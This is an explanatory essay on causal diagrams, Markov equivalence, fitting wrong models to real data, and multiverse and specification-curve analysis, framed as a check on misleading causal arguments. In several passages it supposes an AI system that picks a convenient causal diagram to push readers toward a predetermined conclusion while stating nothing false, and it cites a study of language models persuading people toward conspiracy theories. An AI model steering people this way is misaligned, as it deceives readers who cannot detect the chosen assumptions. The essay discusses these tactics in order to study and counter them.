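# Reporting conclusions under rival causal diagrams as a check on cherry-picked assumptions

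## What is a causal diagram, and how can choosing one decide the answer?

A causal diagram is a drawing of variables in which each arrow runs from a cause to one of its effects. Epidemiologists, economists and other social scientists use these diagrams to work out how one thing affects another when they have no experiment, only records of what people did and what happened to them afterwards. The diagram determines which other variables they must hold fixed in the calculation and which they must not. Two researchers with the same records but different diagrams can therefore reach different answers even if both calculate correctly.

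Now suppose the researcher is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and it tells a reader who knows nothing about the field that the experts are wrong about what causes some disease or economic trend. It supplies data, a calculation and a small diagram. The reader checks each arrow and finds nothing to object to, because each describes something that probably does happen. The reader can also have someone check the calculation. But a newcomer would find it much harder to notice that another diagram, with equally reasonable arrows, would have made the same data support the experts.

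People already use AI authorship to lend authority to claims of this kind. Tuoi Tre News (2025) carried a report on a paper that disputes the human cause of global warming and claims Grok 3, Elon Musk's AI model, as its sole writer. Its promoters marketed it as neutral and scrupulously logical, and one blog post supporting it drew more than a million views. This was a fairly crude case, since specialists could point to references they considered unsound. Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, replied that a single paper does not outweigh evidence collected over decades. That gives a layperson a sensible reason to distrust the conclusion, but it doesn't help them see where an argument with sound references and correct arithmetic might have gone wrong.

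### The parts of a diagram

A causal diagram is technically called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. "Directed" means that every link has an arrowhead. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, so no variable ends up causing itself (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*).

An arrow in a causal diagram is a weak claim. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, point out that whoever draws one need not know whether the effect is positive or negative, large or small. A missing arrow is a much stronger claim, because it fixes the direct effect at exactly zero. A reader who checks only the arrows that are drawn will therefore miss the stronger assumptions, which are easy to overlook because nothing on the page marks them.

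Before anyone draws a diagram there has to be a question, and it has to be an exact one. Statisticians call the quantity they are trying to learn the *estimand*. "Does marriage make people happier?" sounds exact, but Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, counts four situations inside it (staying single, marrying, divorcing, staying married) and hence six possible comparisons. A common estimand is the average treatment effect:

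E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it, and E is the average over a stated population. Nobody observes both outcomes for one person, so estimating this average requires assumptions. The average is a *total effect*, meaning it includes every route by which the treatment changes the outcome.

One kind of third variable is a *confounder*, which causes both the supposed cause and the outcome. In Bulbulia's example, smoking causes both yellow fingers and cancer. People with yellow fingers therefore get more cancer, but cleaning their fingers would not prevent it. When an analyst compares smokers only with smokers and non-smokers only with non-smokers, the association between yellow fingers and cancer disappears. Comparing within groups like this is called adjusting for a variable, or holding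 it fixed.

A *mediator* is a variable through which the cause acts. For example, exercise lowers blood pressure partly by reducing body weight. An analyst who compares only people of the same weight leaves out that part of the benefit and will underestimate the total effect of exercise.

A *collider* is a variable that two others both cause, and adjusting for it can create an association between them where none existed. Bulbulia imagines an experiment that randomly assigns people to meet in a community centre or a place of worship, where the setting has no effect on health. Suppose religious settings and good health both make people more cooperative. Among highly cooperative people, those from the community centre had no religious setting to encourage them, so more of them must owe their cooperativeness to good health. Within this group, the place of worship will therefore look bad for health.

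The *adjustment set* is the list of variables that the analyst holds fixed. In the yellow-fingers case it contains only smoking. In Bulbulia's experiment it is empty, because random assignment has balanced the groups (apart from chance differences), and adding cooperativeness would bias an otherwise sound result.

To choose which variables to adjust for in a larger diagram (the adjustment set), analysts usually use the back-door rule of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory. A path is any route between two variables along the links of the diagram, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path runs from the supposed cause to the outcome and begins with an arrow pointing *into* the supposed cause. Such a path can make the two variables move together even if neither affects the other. In Bulbulia's statement of the rule, the adjustment set must contain nothing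 that the supposed cause affects, and it must close every back-door path. Holding a variable fixed closes any path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A collider keeps its path closed until the analyst adjusts for it.

If an adjustment set meets both conditions, the association that remains is the causal effect, provided that the diagram is right and the data contain treated and untreated people of every relevant kind. The rule depends only on the diagram's arrows, not on correlations or sample sizes, so an analyst can apply it flawlessly before seeing any data, but it can't detect a wrong diagram.

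### Three correlations and three diagrams

A small example shows how much can depend on this. Imagine a survey that records how much people exercise (X), how good their mood is (Y) and how well they sleep (Z). The analyst has standardised all three, which means rescaling each to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The numbers are invented, and the relations are linear:

- X and Y have a correlation of 0.30.
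- X and Z have a correlation of 0.50.
- Y and Z have a correlation of 0.60.

With standardised variables the slope of Y on X, before any adjustment, is just their correlation. People who exercise one standard deviation more than average have, on average, a mood 0.30 standard deviations better than average. To adjust for sleep, the analyst uses the textbook formula for a regression with two explanatory variables:

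slope of Y on X, holding Z fixed = (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.50²) = (0.30 − 0.30) / 0.75 = 0

Among people who sleep equally well, those who exercise more are in no better mood. The slope that adjusts for sleep and the slope that doesn't both describe the survey correctly, but to say how exercise affects mood, the analyst has to decide which one to report.

Suppose first that exercise improves sleep and good sleep improves mood. The diagram is X → Z → Y, and sleep is a mediator. No arrow points into X, so there is no back-door path and the right adjustment set is empty. The total effect is 0.30, the product of the two steps along the path (0.50 × 0.60). The adjusted slope of zero instead measures how much exercise would improve mood if sleep could not change.

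But perhaps sleeping well gives people more energy for exercise and also puts them in a better mood. Then the diagram is X ← Z → Y, sleep is a confounder, and the analyst must adjust for it to close the back-door path through Z. Under this diagram, exercise has no effect on mood, and the whole correlation of 0.30 comes from sleep.

Mood might instead come first. If cheerful people sleep better and rested people exercise more, the diagram is Y → Z → X. Exercise again has no effect on mood, because no chain of arrows leads from X to Y. The association comes from mood's effect on exercise, which is 0.30.

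| Diagram | Story | Hold sleep fixed? | Effect of exercise on mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | Exercise improves sleep, sleep improves mood | No | 0.30 |
| X ← Z → Y | Sleep improves both | Yes | 0 |
| Y → Z → X | Mood improves sleep, sleep makes exercise easier | Yes | 0 |

Every arrow in this table is plausible, and most people could confirm each one from their own lives. An AI told to argue that exercise lifts mood can draw the mediator diagram and report 0.30. If told to argue that it doesn't, the AI can draw the confounder diagram, explain correctly that confounders need adjustment, and report zero. It would use the same survey both times and wouldn't need to invent anything.

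### Why more data do not help

A bigger survey would not show which diagram is right. It would estimate the three correlations more precisely, but each diagram would fit them as well as before, because all three imply the same independences. In each, exercise and mood are independent once sleep is fixed, and no other pair is independent, whether or not the third variable is fixed. Averin and colleagues use these same three arrangements to illustrate that no test of independence can separate them. Diagrams that imply all the same independences are called *Markov equivalent*.

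Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, derive this equivalence from Bayes' rule, which lets the same joint probability start from either variable: P(x)P(z|x) = P(z)P(x|z). In the mediator diagram, the probability of any combination of exercise (x), sleep (z) and mood (y) is P(x)P(z|x)P(y|z). Applying Bayes' rule to the first two factors gives P(z)P(x|z)P(y|z), the formula for the confounder diagram. Applying it again to sleep and mood gives P(y)P(z|y)P(x|z), the formula for the diagram in which mood comes first. The three formulas describe the same distribution, so any survey results that one diagram can produce, the other two can produce as well.

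The data can still rule out some diagrams. If exercise and mood each affected sleep and had no other connection, sleep would be a collider, X → Z ← Y, and exercise and mood would be uncorrelated in the survey as a whole. A correlation of 0.30 in a large sample rules that diagram out. (Had the correlation been zero and the other two unchanged, adjusting for sleep would have produced a slope of −0.30 / 0.75 = −0.40, an apparent harmful effect of exercise created entirely by the adjustment.) Verma and Pearl showed that two diagrams are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. Data can test those features but often can't determine the direction of the remaining arrows.

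The problem is worse when the adjusted slope is not exactly zero, as it is in the example. If exercise, sleep and mood all have direct links with one another, there are six ways to arrange the arrows without a loop. All six are equivalent by Verma and Pearl's criterion, because no collider has two causes that lack a link. If the adjusted slope were 0.10 and the unadjusted one 0.30, for example, the survey still could not show whether sleep is a mediator or a confounder. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000) state in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds.

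*Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) notes that further assumptions about the form of the data can in principle distinguish between equivalent diagrams. One such assumption is that the random influences on each variable all have the same variance. The variable at the start of the arrows then has the smallest variance, because each of the others adds the influence of its cause to a random part of the same size. That variable is exercise in the first diagram, sleep in the second and mood in the third, so an analyst could tell the three apart from the raw measurements, before standardising them. This approach has its uses, but here the analyst would have to defend the claim that the random influences on exercise, measured in hours, have the same variance as those on mood, measured on a questionnaire. That seems no easier to defend than the arrow it would replace.

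Trade union members earn more than other workers, and analysts disagree about whether to adjust for occupation. If people's occupations affect both their chance of joining a union and their pay, occupation is a confounder. If union membership affects which jobs people get, occupation is a mediator. Okubo (2026) examines this case in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* and concludes that the choice of label is "a claim about the world, not about the data".

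So we need information from outside the table of correlations to choose between the diagrams. Timing is the easiest to get. If the survey measured sleep in the week before it measured exercise, that week's sleep cannot be a result of the later exercise, although exercise in earlier months might still have affected it. An experiment gives stronger evidence. If researchers assigned people at random to exercise more, mood would improve under the mediator diagram and not change under the other two. An experiment on sleep would be even more informative, because improving people's sleep would change only mood if sleep is a mediator, only exercise if mood comes first, and both if sleep is a confounder.

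### Choosing assumptions for their conclusion

Without such information, whoever makes the argument has some freedom in choosing a diagram. Ellison and Rhoma count this flexibility among the strengths of causal diagrams, since it lets researchers explore ideas about processes that nobody fully understands, but they also trace much of the diagrams' ambiguity to it. *Assumption cherry-picking* is the misuse of this freedom by choosing, from several defensible causal diagrams, one that makes the data support a predetermined conclusion, and then presenting that conclusion as if it followed from the data alone.

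Choosing a diagram this way can mislead even when the stated premises are true. In the exercise example, the survey results are true, and good sleep very probably does make people more inclined to exercise, but the diagram leaves things out, such as an arrow from exercise back to later sleep. A fact-checker can catch an AI that reports a correlation of 0.30 when the survey found 0.10, but may not catch an omission like this.

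Cherry-picking assumptions also differs from selective citation. Someone who cites four favourable studies and hides ten unfavourable ones is withholding evidence, and a reader can search for the other ten. Someone who cherry-picks assumptions can disclose every study and every row of data and still steer the conclusion, because the diagram determines what they are evidence for.

A remedy for false statements may not prevent an AI from cherry-picking a causal diagram. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. The models moved beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Instructing the models to provide only accurate information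 greatly weakened the case for the conspiracies, which suggests that this instruction can help against false premises. The experiments did not involve causal diagrams, though, and the instruction would probably help less there, because an AI could state nothing false and still pick the arrows that suit its conclusion.

An honest analyst and a cherry-picking one can draw the same diagram, and a reader who sees only that diagram can't tell them apart. A check that depended on detecting bad faith would therefore be of little use.

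The proposed check requires an AI that argues for a causal claim to state its conclusion under several plausible causal diagrams. Bulbulia advises human researchers to do the same when experts disagree about the causal structure. A second model may propose some of the diagrams, so that the AI making the argument does not choose them all.

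## How far can the choice of diagram bend a conclusion?

In the exercise example, changing the diagram moved the answer from 0.30 to zero. Someone who can also pick which variables go into the diagram has much more room to change the answer. In *Cheating with Models*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2021) worked out the largest correlation a person can appear to find between two variables by fitting a wrong diagram to genuine data.

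They imagine an analyst who wants to convince a lay audience that two variables, X1 and Xn, are strongly related. The analyst has an enormous sample, never tampers with it and calculates everything correctly. The analyst cheats only by choosing up to n − 2 other variables from a large pool and drawing the arrows.

The analyst fits the diagram by regressing each variable on its direct causes. Together the regressions predict a correlation for every pair of variables, including pairs that no arrow joins. The predictions for those pairs depend on the missing arrows as well as on the data, so they can be badly wrong.

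Eliaz and colleagues require only that the fitted model reproduce each variable's own distribution, which for normally distributed data means its average and variance. They think even an untrained audience could enforce this, since people would distrust an economic model that predicts wild swings in inflation when inflation has been steady. Checking whether two variables move together as predicted is harder, and they assume the audience doesn't try.

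If the true correlation is r, then for almost any set of correlations among the chosen variables, the largest correlation the analyst can produce with n variables is

(cos(arccos r / (n − 1)))^(n − 1)

The formula is easier to understand as geometry. Picture each standardised variable as a direction in space, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between them. Uncorrelated variables are then at right angles. The analyst does best with a simple chain, X1 → X2 → … → Xn, in which the intermediate variables divide the angle between X1 and Xn into equal steps. Small angles mean high correlations between neighbours, and the chain's prediction for its two ends is the product of those correlations. When X1 and Xn are in truth uncorrelated (r = 0), this gives:

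| Variables in the chain (n) | Angle of each step | Correlation between neighbours | Predicted correlation between X1 and Xn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 10° | 0.98 | 0.87 |

With enough variables, the analyst can bring the predicted correlation between X1 and Xn as close to one as they like, even if the two actually move in opposite directions. By the same formula, ten variables can turn a true correlation of −0.50 into a predicted 0.78. Because no arrow in the chain points into X1, the analyst can present the predicted correlation as a causal effect.

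The result depends on the variables being normally distributed or on the analyst assuming linear relations. Eliaz and colleagues show that for variables with two equally likely values, no chain can predict a correlation above e^(r − 1), where r is the true correlation. This limit is about 0.37 when r is zero.

### The trick with three variables

The case of n = 3 is small enough to build by hand. Take two standardised variables, X1 and X3, that are uncorrelated, and let

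X2 = (X1 + X3) / √2

Dividing by √2 keeps the variance of X2 at (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, because the variances of uncorrelated variables add. X2 has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both X1 and X3. The analyst now draws the chain X1 → X2 → X3. Each regression gives a slope of 0.71, so the chain implies a correlation of (1/√2) × (1/√2) = 0.50 between X1 and X3, although their actual correlation is zero.

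No other choice of X2 would make the product of its correlations with X1 and X3 larger. Since X1 and X3 are uncorrelated, the shares of X2's variance that they account for (the squares of the two correlations) can't add up to more than one. Under that limit, the product is largest when each share is a half.

Suppose X1 is a student's maths mark, X3 is their music mark, and the school combines the two into an overall score, X2. Students who are good at maths tend to have high overall scores, and students with high overall scores tend to be good at music. It doesn't follow that students who are good at maths tend to be good at music, because some students owe their high scores to maths and others to music. The overall score is a collider in the correct diagram, X1 → X2 ← X3, but the analyst has treated it as a mediator, as if maths raised the overall score, which then raised the music mark.

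Anyone with the full data can expose this by calculating the correlation between X1 and X3 directly and finding zero where the chain predicted 0.50. The chain also implies that maths and music are unrelated among students with the same overall score. The regression formula from the exercise example gives a very different answer:

slope of X3 on X1, holding X2 fixed = (0 − 0.71 × 0.71) / (1 − 0.71²) = −0.50 / 0.50 = −1

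Among students with equal overall scores, each extra point in maths comes with one point less in music.

Real variables can come close to the theoretical limit. In country data from a World Health Organization database, urban population and deaths from liver cancer have a correlation of only 0.05. When Eliaz and colleagues placed coal consumption between the two, the chain predicted a correlation of 0.43, where the formula allows at most 0.525. The chain also has a plausible explanation, that cities burn coal and coal causes cancer.

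An analyst with more candidate variables to choose from can produce a larger false correlation. *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, searched the same database for the best intermediate variable and found that ten candidates produced only a modest false correlation, while hundreds brought it close to the limit. Letting a standard algorithm choose the diagram wouldn't necessarily help. The Chow-Liu algorithm, which allows each variable at most one direct cause, would select the same chain if the analyst had already picked the variables that suit it.

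### What remains after checking the fit

A reader can therefore stop this kind of cheating by comparing predicted correlations with observed ones, but only if somebody has measured X1 and Xn in the same people or places, and often nobody has. Eliaz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to show that its new drug improves ten-year survival. It can't observe that for ten years, so it relies on a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, that responds to the drug and that past records link to survival. If the company has many biomarkers to choose from, it can pick one that makes the drug look good, and nobody can yet check the predicted correlation against an observed one. An AI is in much the same position if it concludes that A affects C from one study linking A to B and another linking B to C.

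Even with complete data, the comparison eliminates only diagrams that fit badly. The exercise diagrams with sleep as a mediator and as a confounder are Markov equivalent, so the comparison can't eliminate either one, even though exercise affects mood only in the mediator diagram.

The disagreement between diagrams that fit equally well can extend to the sign of the effect. Keep the correlation of 0.30 between exercise and mood, but replace sleep with how energetic people feel, and say that energy has a correlation of 0.60 with exercise and 0.80 with mood (these numbers are invented too). Draw a direct link between every pair of variables, so that the diagram implies no independences and the data can't contradict it. If exercise gives people energy, energy is a mediator and the total effect of exercise on mood is 0.30. If energetic people take more exercise, energy is a confounder, and the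 effect is

(0.30 − 0.60 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.60²) = −0.18 / 0.64 = −0.28

So one diagram makes exercise good for mood and the other makes it bad, and both reproduce every correlation in the survey perfectly.

A wrong causal diagram can still produce forecasts that are correct on average, so checking whether forecasts run too high or too low may not expose it. Spiegler (2019), in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, considers a person who fits a diagram to long-run data, observes one variable and uses the diagram to estimate the others. The estimates can be wrong on particular occasions, but Spiegler proves that the errors cancel out for every possible distribution of the data if and only if the diagram is *perfect*, meaning that an arrow joins any two variables that are both direct causes of a third.

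A simplified version of one of his examples shows what goes wrong otherwise. A manager believes that staff arrive late if the train or the bus is delayed, and that the two delays are unrelated. In fact, the delays always occur together, on half of all days. When staff are late, the manager considers three equally likely explanations (only the train, only the bus, or both) and puts the chance of a bus delay at two-thirds. When staff are on time, the manager puts it at zero. Staff are late on half of all days, so the manager's average estimate is one-third. The true frequency of bus delays is one-half, and the manager underestimates it because the assumed diagram has no arrow between the two causes.

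This doesn't help anyone choose between the exercise diagrams, because the mediator and confounder diagrams are both perfect and so give correct averages whether or not they are true. A diagram is perfect exactly when the data leave the direction of every arrow open. The chains in *Cheating with Models* are also perfect, so they preserve the distribution of each variable even though they produce a false correlation between two of them. Spiegler shows that if the data are normally distributed, no diagram produces biased averages. A good record of average forecasts is therefore very weak evidence that the arrows point the right way.

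### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) examined how much researchers' answers vary in practice. They gave 73 independent teams the same international survey data and the same hypothesis, that more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. Some teams found large negative effects and others large positive ones.

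Borjas and Breznau (2026) describe the procedure in more detail in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. Each team of one to three researchers first reproduced a published study that had found no effect. It then extended the analysis as it thought best, using survey waves from 1985 to 2016 and updated immigration figures. The organisers converted the results to a common scale: the change in the probability that a person supports government provision when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point.

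Borjas and Breznau analysed 1,253 estimates from 71 of the teams. Most were near zero, but a tenth were at or below −7.1 percentage points and another tenth were at or above 5.2. Taken literally, these more extreme estimates imply that a rise in the immigrant share from 10% to 11% could reduce the share of the population that supports social programmes by 7 percentage points or increase it by 5.

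Some of this spread comes from teams answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the data contained at least two measures of immigration and six outcomes, ranging from health care to housing, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. Immigration could plausibly reduce support for public housing but have no effect on support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but said their aim had been to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the spread still comes from many kinds of choices, so it doesn't show how much the teams differed in their causal diagrams.

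### Did the teams find what they wanted to find?

Before the analysis began, the organisers asked every researcher whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Borjas and Breznau used the answers to classify 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members answered 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one member answered 1 or 2.

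The simple averages differed only a little. Pro-immigration teams estimated an average effect of 1.4 percentage points, moderate teams −0.8 and anti-immigration teams −1.9. The teams differed more in their extreme estimates: 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. After adjusting for team size and the researchers' academic disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau estimated an average gap of 8.5 percentage points between the pro- and anti-immigration teams, with a standard error of 3.1. That gap is equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

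They traced much of this gap to combinations of five decisions:

- whether to merge the questions about different social programmes into one outcome
- whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants already present or as the yearly flow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include all available countries
- whether to include the 2016 survey

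Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results on average, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive. Borjas and Breznau calculate that the five decisions account for 68% of the gap, or 54% if they measure a team's views differently. But none of the five is about which variable causes which, so even if the analysis is right, it shows researchers bending results through other parts of the specification.

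Other participants had also graded each team's research design without knowing the team's identity or results. Moderate teams received the highest average grade, 0.35 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. The graders may have spotted weak designs or just preferred conventional ones. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional design could be closer to the truth.

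The 2022 study had concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. The reversal stems from a disagreement about a causal diagram. The 2022 study adjusted for the features of each team's model while testing whether the team's views mattered. Borjas and Breznau object that those features are mediators. If researchers' views affect their results by leading them to choose certain models, then comparing only researchers who chose similar models hides the effect.

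Their own adjustment for academic discipline raises a similar problem. They treat discipline as a confounder because training may shape both a researcher's politics and methods. But politics may also influence which discipline a researcher chooses. To the extent that it does, discipline is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect they want to measure. This matters because the gap is small without the adjustment.

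Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but rejected the conclusion. They argue that a coding error in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant once the error is corrected. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which reproduces parts of their comment, each of these teams was alone in its disciplinary category. A team alone in its category can't be compared with others in that category, so it drops out when the analysis adjusts for discipline. Auspurg and Brüderl also found no significant effect when they used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 study.

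In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false and see no reason to correct their conclusions. Their original article had reported similar results with two other ways of coding discipline. It had also described the evidence as exploratory, since only nine teams were anti-immigration and researchers' political views were not randomly assigned.

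The result may depend on how one classifies four teams, so it is weak support for a claim about researchers in general, whether or not the coding was an error. The experiment is good evidence that competent people can reach opposite answers from the same data, but it doesn't show how often they do so because of what they already believed.

Both sides tried to settle the matter by running many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found an effect of ideology, significant at the 10% level, in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant positive effect in three, which were the version Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants. Both pairs used the same 71 teams' results, but they disagreed about which versions were reasonable enough to include.

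## What do multiverse and specification-curve analysis reveal, and what do they mix together?

Borjas and Breznau's 883 versions and Auspurg and Brüderl's 84 are examples of *multiverse analysis*, the practice of running and reporting many defensible versions of an analysis instead of one. Each version is a *specification*, a complete set of choices about the sample, measures, controls and statistical method. If an AI had to report every defensible specification, it could not show readers only the one that suits its conclusion.

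Multiverse analysis works well for many choices, but not for those that depend on a causal diagram, because specifications that suit different diagrams often answer different questions and a multiverse can mix the answers together.

### One survey, 120 datasets

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) gave the method its name. Its example was two surveys about the menstrual cycle and women's attitudes. In the first, the original researchers found that single women in the fertile part of their cycle were less religious than other single women, while women in relationships showed the opposite pattern.

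To get from the questionnaires to that result, the researchers had to make several choices with no obvious right answer. Steegen and colleagues listed five:

- which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options)
- how to estimate when the next period will start (two options)
- whether to count a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, count her as in a relationship, or leave her out (three options)
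- whether to leave out women with irregular cycles, and how to identify them (three options)
- whether to leave out women who were unsure of their dates (two options)

Where they could, they took the options from earlier papers by the same researchers, who would therefore probably have accepted them. The options give 180 combinations, but 60 are inconsistent because they use one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to date their next period. The remaining 120 datasets all come from the same questionnaires.

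Steegen and colleagues ran the original test on every one. Seven gave a statistically significant result at the 5% level, including the one the original researchers published. If there were no effect, we would expect about six.

The second survey allowed 210 datasets, and the results were more mixed. The share of significant results ranged from 8% for attitudes to economic policy to 57% for which presidential candidate women would donate to. For attitudes to social issues, the result depended mostly on how Steegen and colleagues classified women who gave an ambiguous answer about dating. It was almost always significant when they counted these women as single and never significant when they counted them as being in a relationship. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by wording the question better next time, so the finding is more useful than a general warning that the result is fragile.

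Publishing the analysis plan in advance would have stopped the researchers from choosing after they saw the results. But they would still have reported only one of the 120 datasets, so readers would not have seen any of this.

None of the five choices requires a causal diagram. Choosing whether the fertile days begin on day 6 or day 7 involves no assumption about what causes what, and all 120 datasets are attempts to measure the same thing.

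### Putting the estimates in order and testing them together

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a related three-step method. They applied it to the much-disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously and prepare less.

The analyst starts by listing the reasonable specifications, which must fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate one another. For the hurricane data, Simonsohn and colleagues varied which extreme storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name, which type of regression to use, which version of the hypothesis to test and which controls to include. Combining these choices gave 1,728 specifications.

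Next, the analyst runs them all and plots the estimates from smallest to largest in a *specification curve*. Marks below each estimate show the choices that produced it, so readers can see whether, for example, all the negative estimates come from one type of regression. The hurricane estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more deaths for a feminine name. Nearly all were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant.

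The last step is to ask how surprising the whole curve would be if names had no effect. Counting the significant results isn't enough, because the 1,728 specifications use nearly the same storms and their results tend to be correlated. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes at random, which breaks any real link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They ran all 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets. In 425 of them, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the 37 significant results in the real data are no more than chance would often produce.

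The same test can support a finding. In a hiring experiment, researchers sent employers fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names and reported that those with distinctively Black names received fewer callbacks. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 specifications. All 90 estimated an effect in the same direction, and 85 were significant. Chance would produce this result in fewer than one in 500 shuffled datasets.

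### Three numbers for a thousand estimates

A reader can't easily absorb a thousand estimates, so people summarise them. In 2017 the sociologists Cristobal Young and Katherine Holsteen proposed three measures that other researchers have since used:

- *Sign stability* is the share of estimates that point in the same direction.
- The *significance rate* is the share of specifications that give a statistically significant result.
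- The *robustness ratio* is the estimate divided by its total standard error, which combines the uncertainty from having a limited sample with the spread of estimates across specifications.

For the hurricanes, sign stability is 1,704 / 1,728, or 98.6%, and the significance rate is 37 / 1,728, or 2.1%. The high sign stability is weaker support for the claim than it looks. In the shuffling test, about one dataset in six had agreement at least that lopsided (p = 0.156), even though names could have had no effect in any of them.

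The robustness ratio needs a little more arithmetic. The total standard error is

√(sampling variance + variance of the estimates across specifications)

Suppose an estimate is 0.20, its ordinary standard error is 0.06, and the estimates from different specifications have a standard deviation of 0.08. The total standard error is √(0.0036 + 0.0064) = 0.10, and the robustness ratio is 0.20 / 0.10, or 2. If the analyst ignored the other specifications, the ratio would be 0.20 / 0.06, or 3.3.

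Adding the two variances makes sense if the specifications are equally good attempts to measure one quantity, so that the differences among their estimates are a kind of noise. Differences that come from using different causal diagrams are not noise of this kind. In the example of exercise, energy and mood, the effect of exercise was 0.30 if energy was a mediator and −0.28 if it was a confounder. A multiverse containing both specifications has a sign stability of 50% and an average of 0.01. Concluding from that average that exercise does almost nothing for mood would be wrong under both diagrams.

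### Two readings of the same teenagers

Two careful specification curves can differ widely, as a dispute about social media shows. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys of adolescents and found that those who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being. In *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter on the same analysis, Orben reports a total sample of 355,358 and says that technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. She thinks an effect of this size is probably too small to justify a change in policy.

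In *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use Is Linked to Poor Mental Health*, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to the same three datasets. They report that the earlier analysis found median effects between −0.01 and −0.04 standard deviations, smaller than the association between well-being and eating potatoes. But their own curves led them to the opposite conclusion, because they found a substantial negative association when they looked at girls and at social media in particular, as Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman recount in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*

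Both conclusions could be right, since they answer different questions. If social media makes girls unhappy but other uses of technology are harmless, an average over both sexes and all kinds of technology will be small. That average is of little use to a parent deciding whether to let a daughter open an account.

The two sides also had reason to disagree about how to measure well-being. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that Orben and Przybylski used complete questionnaires but also single questions and small groups of questions, in every combination, which gave them more than 15,000 short measures. One of the questionnaires has 25 questions and a reliability of about 0.80, so about 80% of the variation in its scores is signal and the rest is noise. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate a reliability of only 0.14 for a single question from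 it and 0.39 for a group of four.

Noise in a measure weakens its correlations with other variables by a factor equal to the square root of the measure's reliability. Suppose the true correlation between technology use and well-being were −0.20. The observed correlation would be about −0.18 with the full questionnaire, about −0.12 with four questions and about −0.07 with a single question. A curve with thousands of short measures will therefore have a median close to zero even when the true association is not close to zero. This is a good reason to distrust the smallest estimates, but it isn't evidence that social media causes unhappiness.

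Choosing the controls is a harder problem. Late-night scrolling may keep teenagers awake, but teenagers who can't sleep may also scroll more, so sleep could be a mediator or a confounder. Running the analysis with and without controlling for sleep would show how much the estimate depends on that choice, but not which estimate to believe.

Neither side persuaded the other. In 2025, Haidt and his co-authors were still writing that later studies by Przybylski and a colleague may have obscured the harm.

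### When the spread has no single meaning

Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that a multiverse is useful when the choice between options is arbitrary, but that researchers often include choices that are not. The number of flawed specifications then grows quickly because the options multiply. Five decisions with two options each give 32 specifications, and if one option is better in every decision, only one specification makes the better choice throughout. The median across all 32 therefore mostly reflects specifications with at least one worse choice.

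The choice of controls is especially prone to this. Del Giudice and Gangestad cite a study that estimated how various factors relate to death rates while adjusting for every possible combination of 13 other variables, including diabetes, heart disease and physical activity. That makes 2¹³, or 8,192, sets of controls for each factor. Some of the 13 variables could be confounders for a given factor, and others could be routes by which it affects death rates. We should expect the estimate to change when the analyst adds or removes them, even if nothing about the true effect is uncertain.

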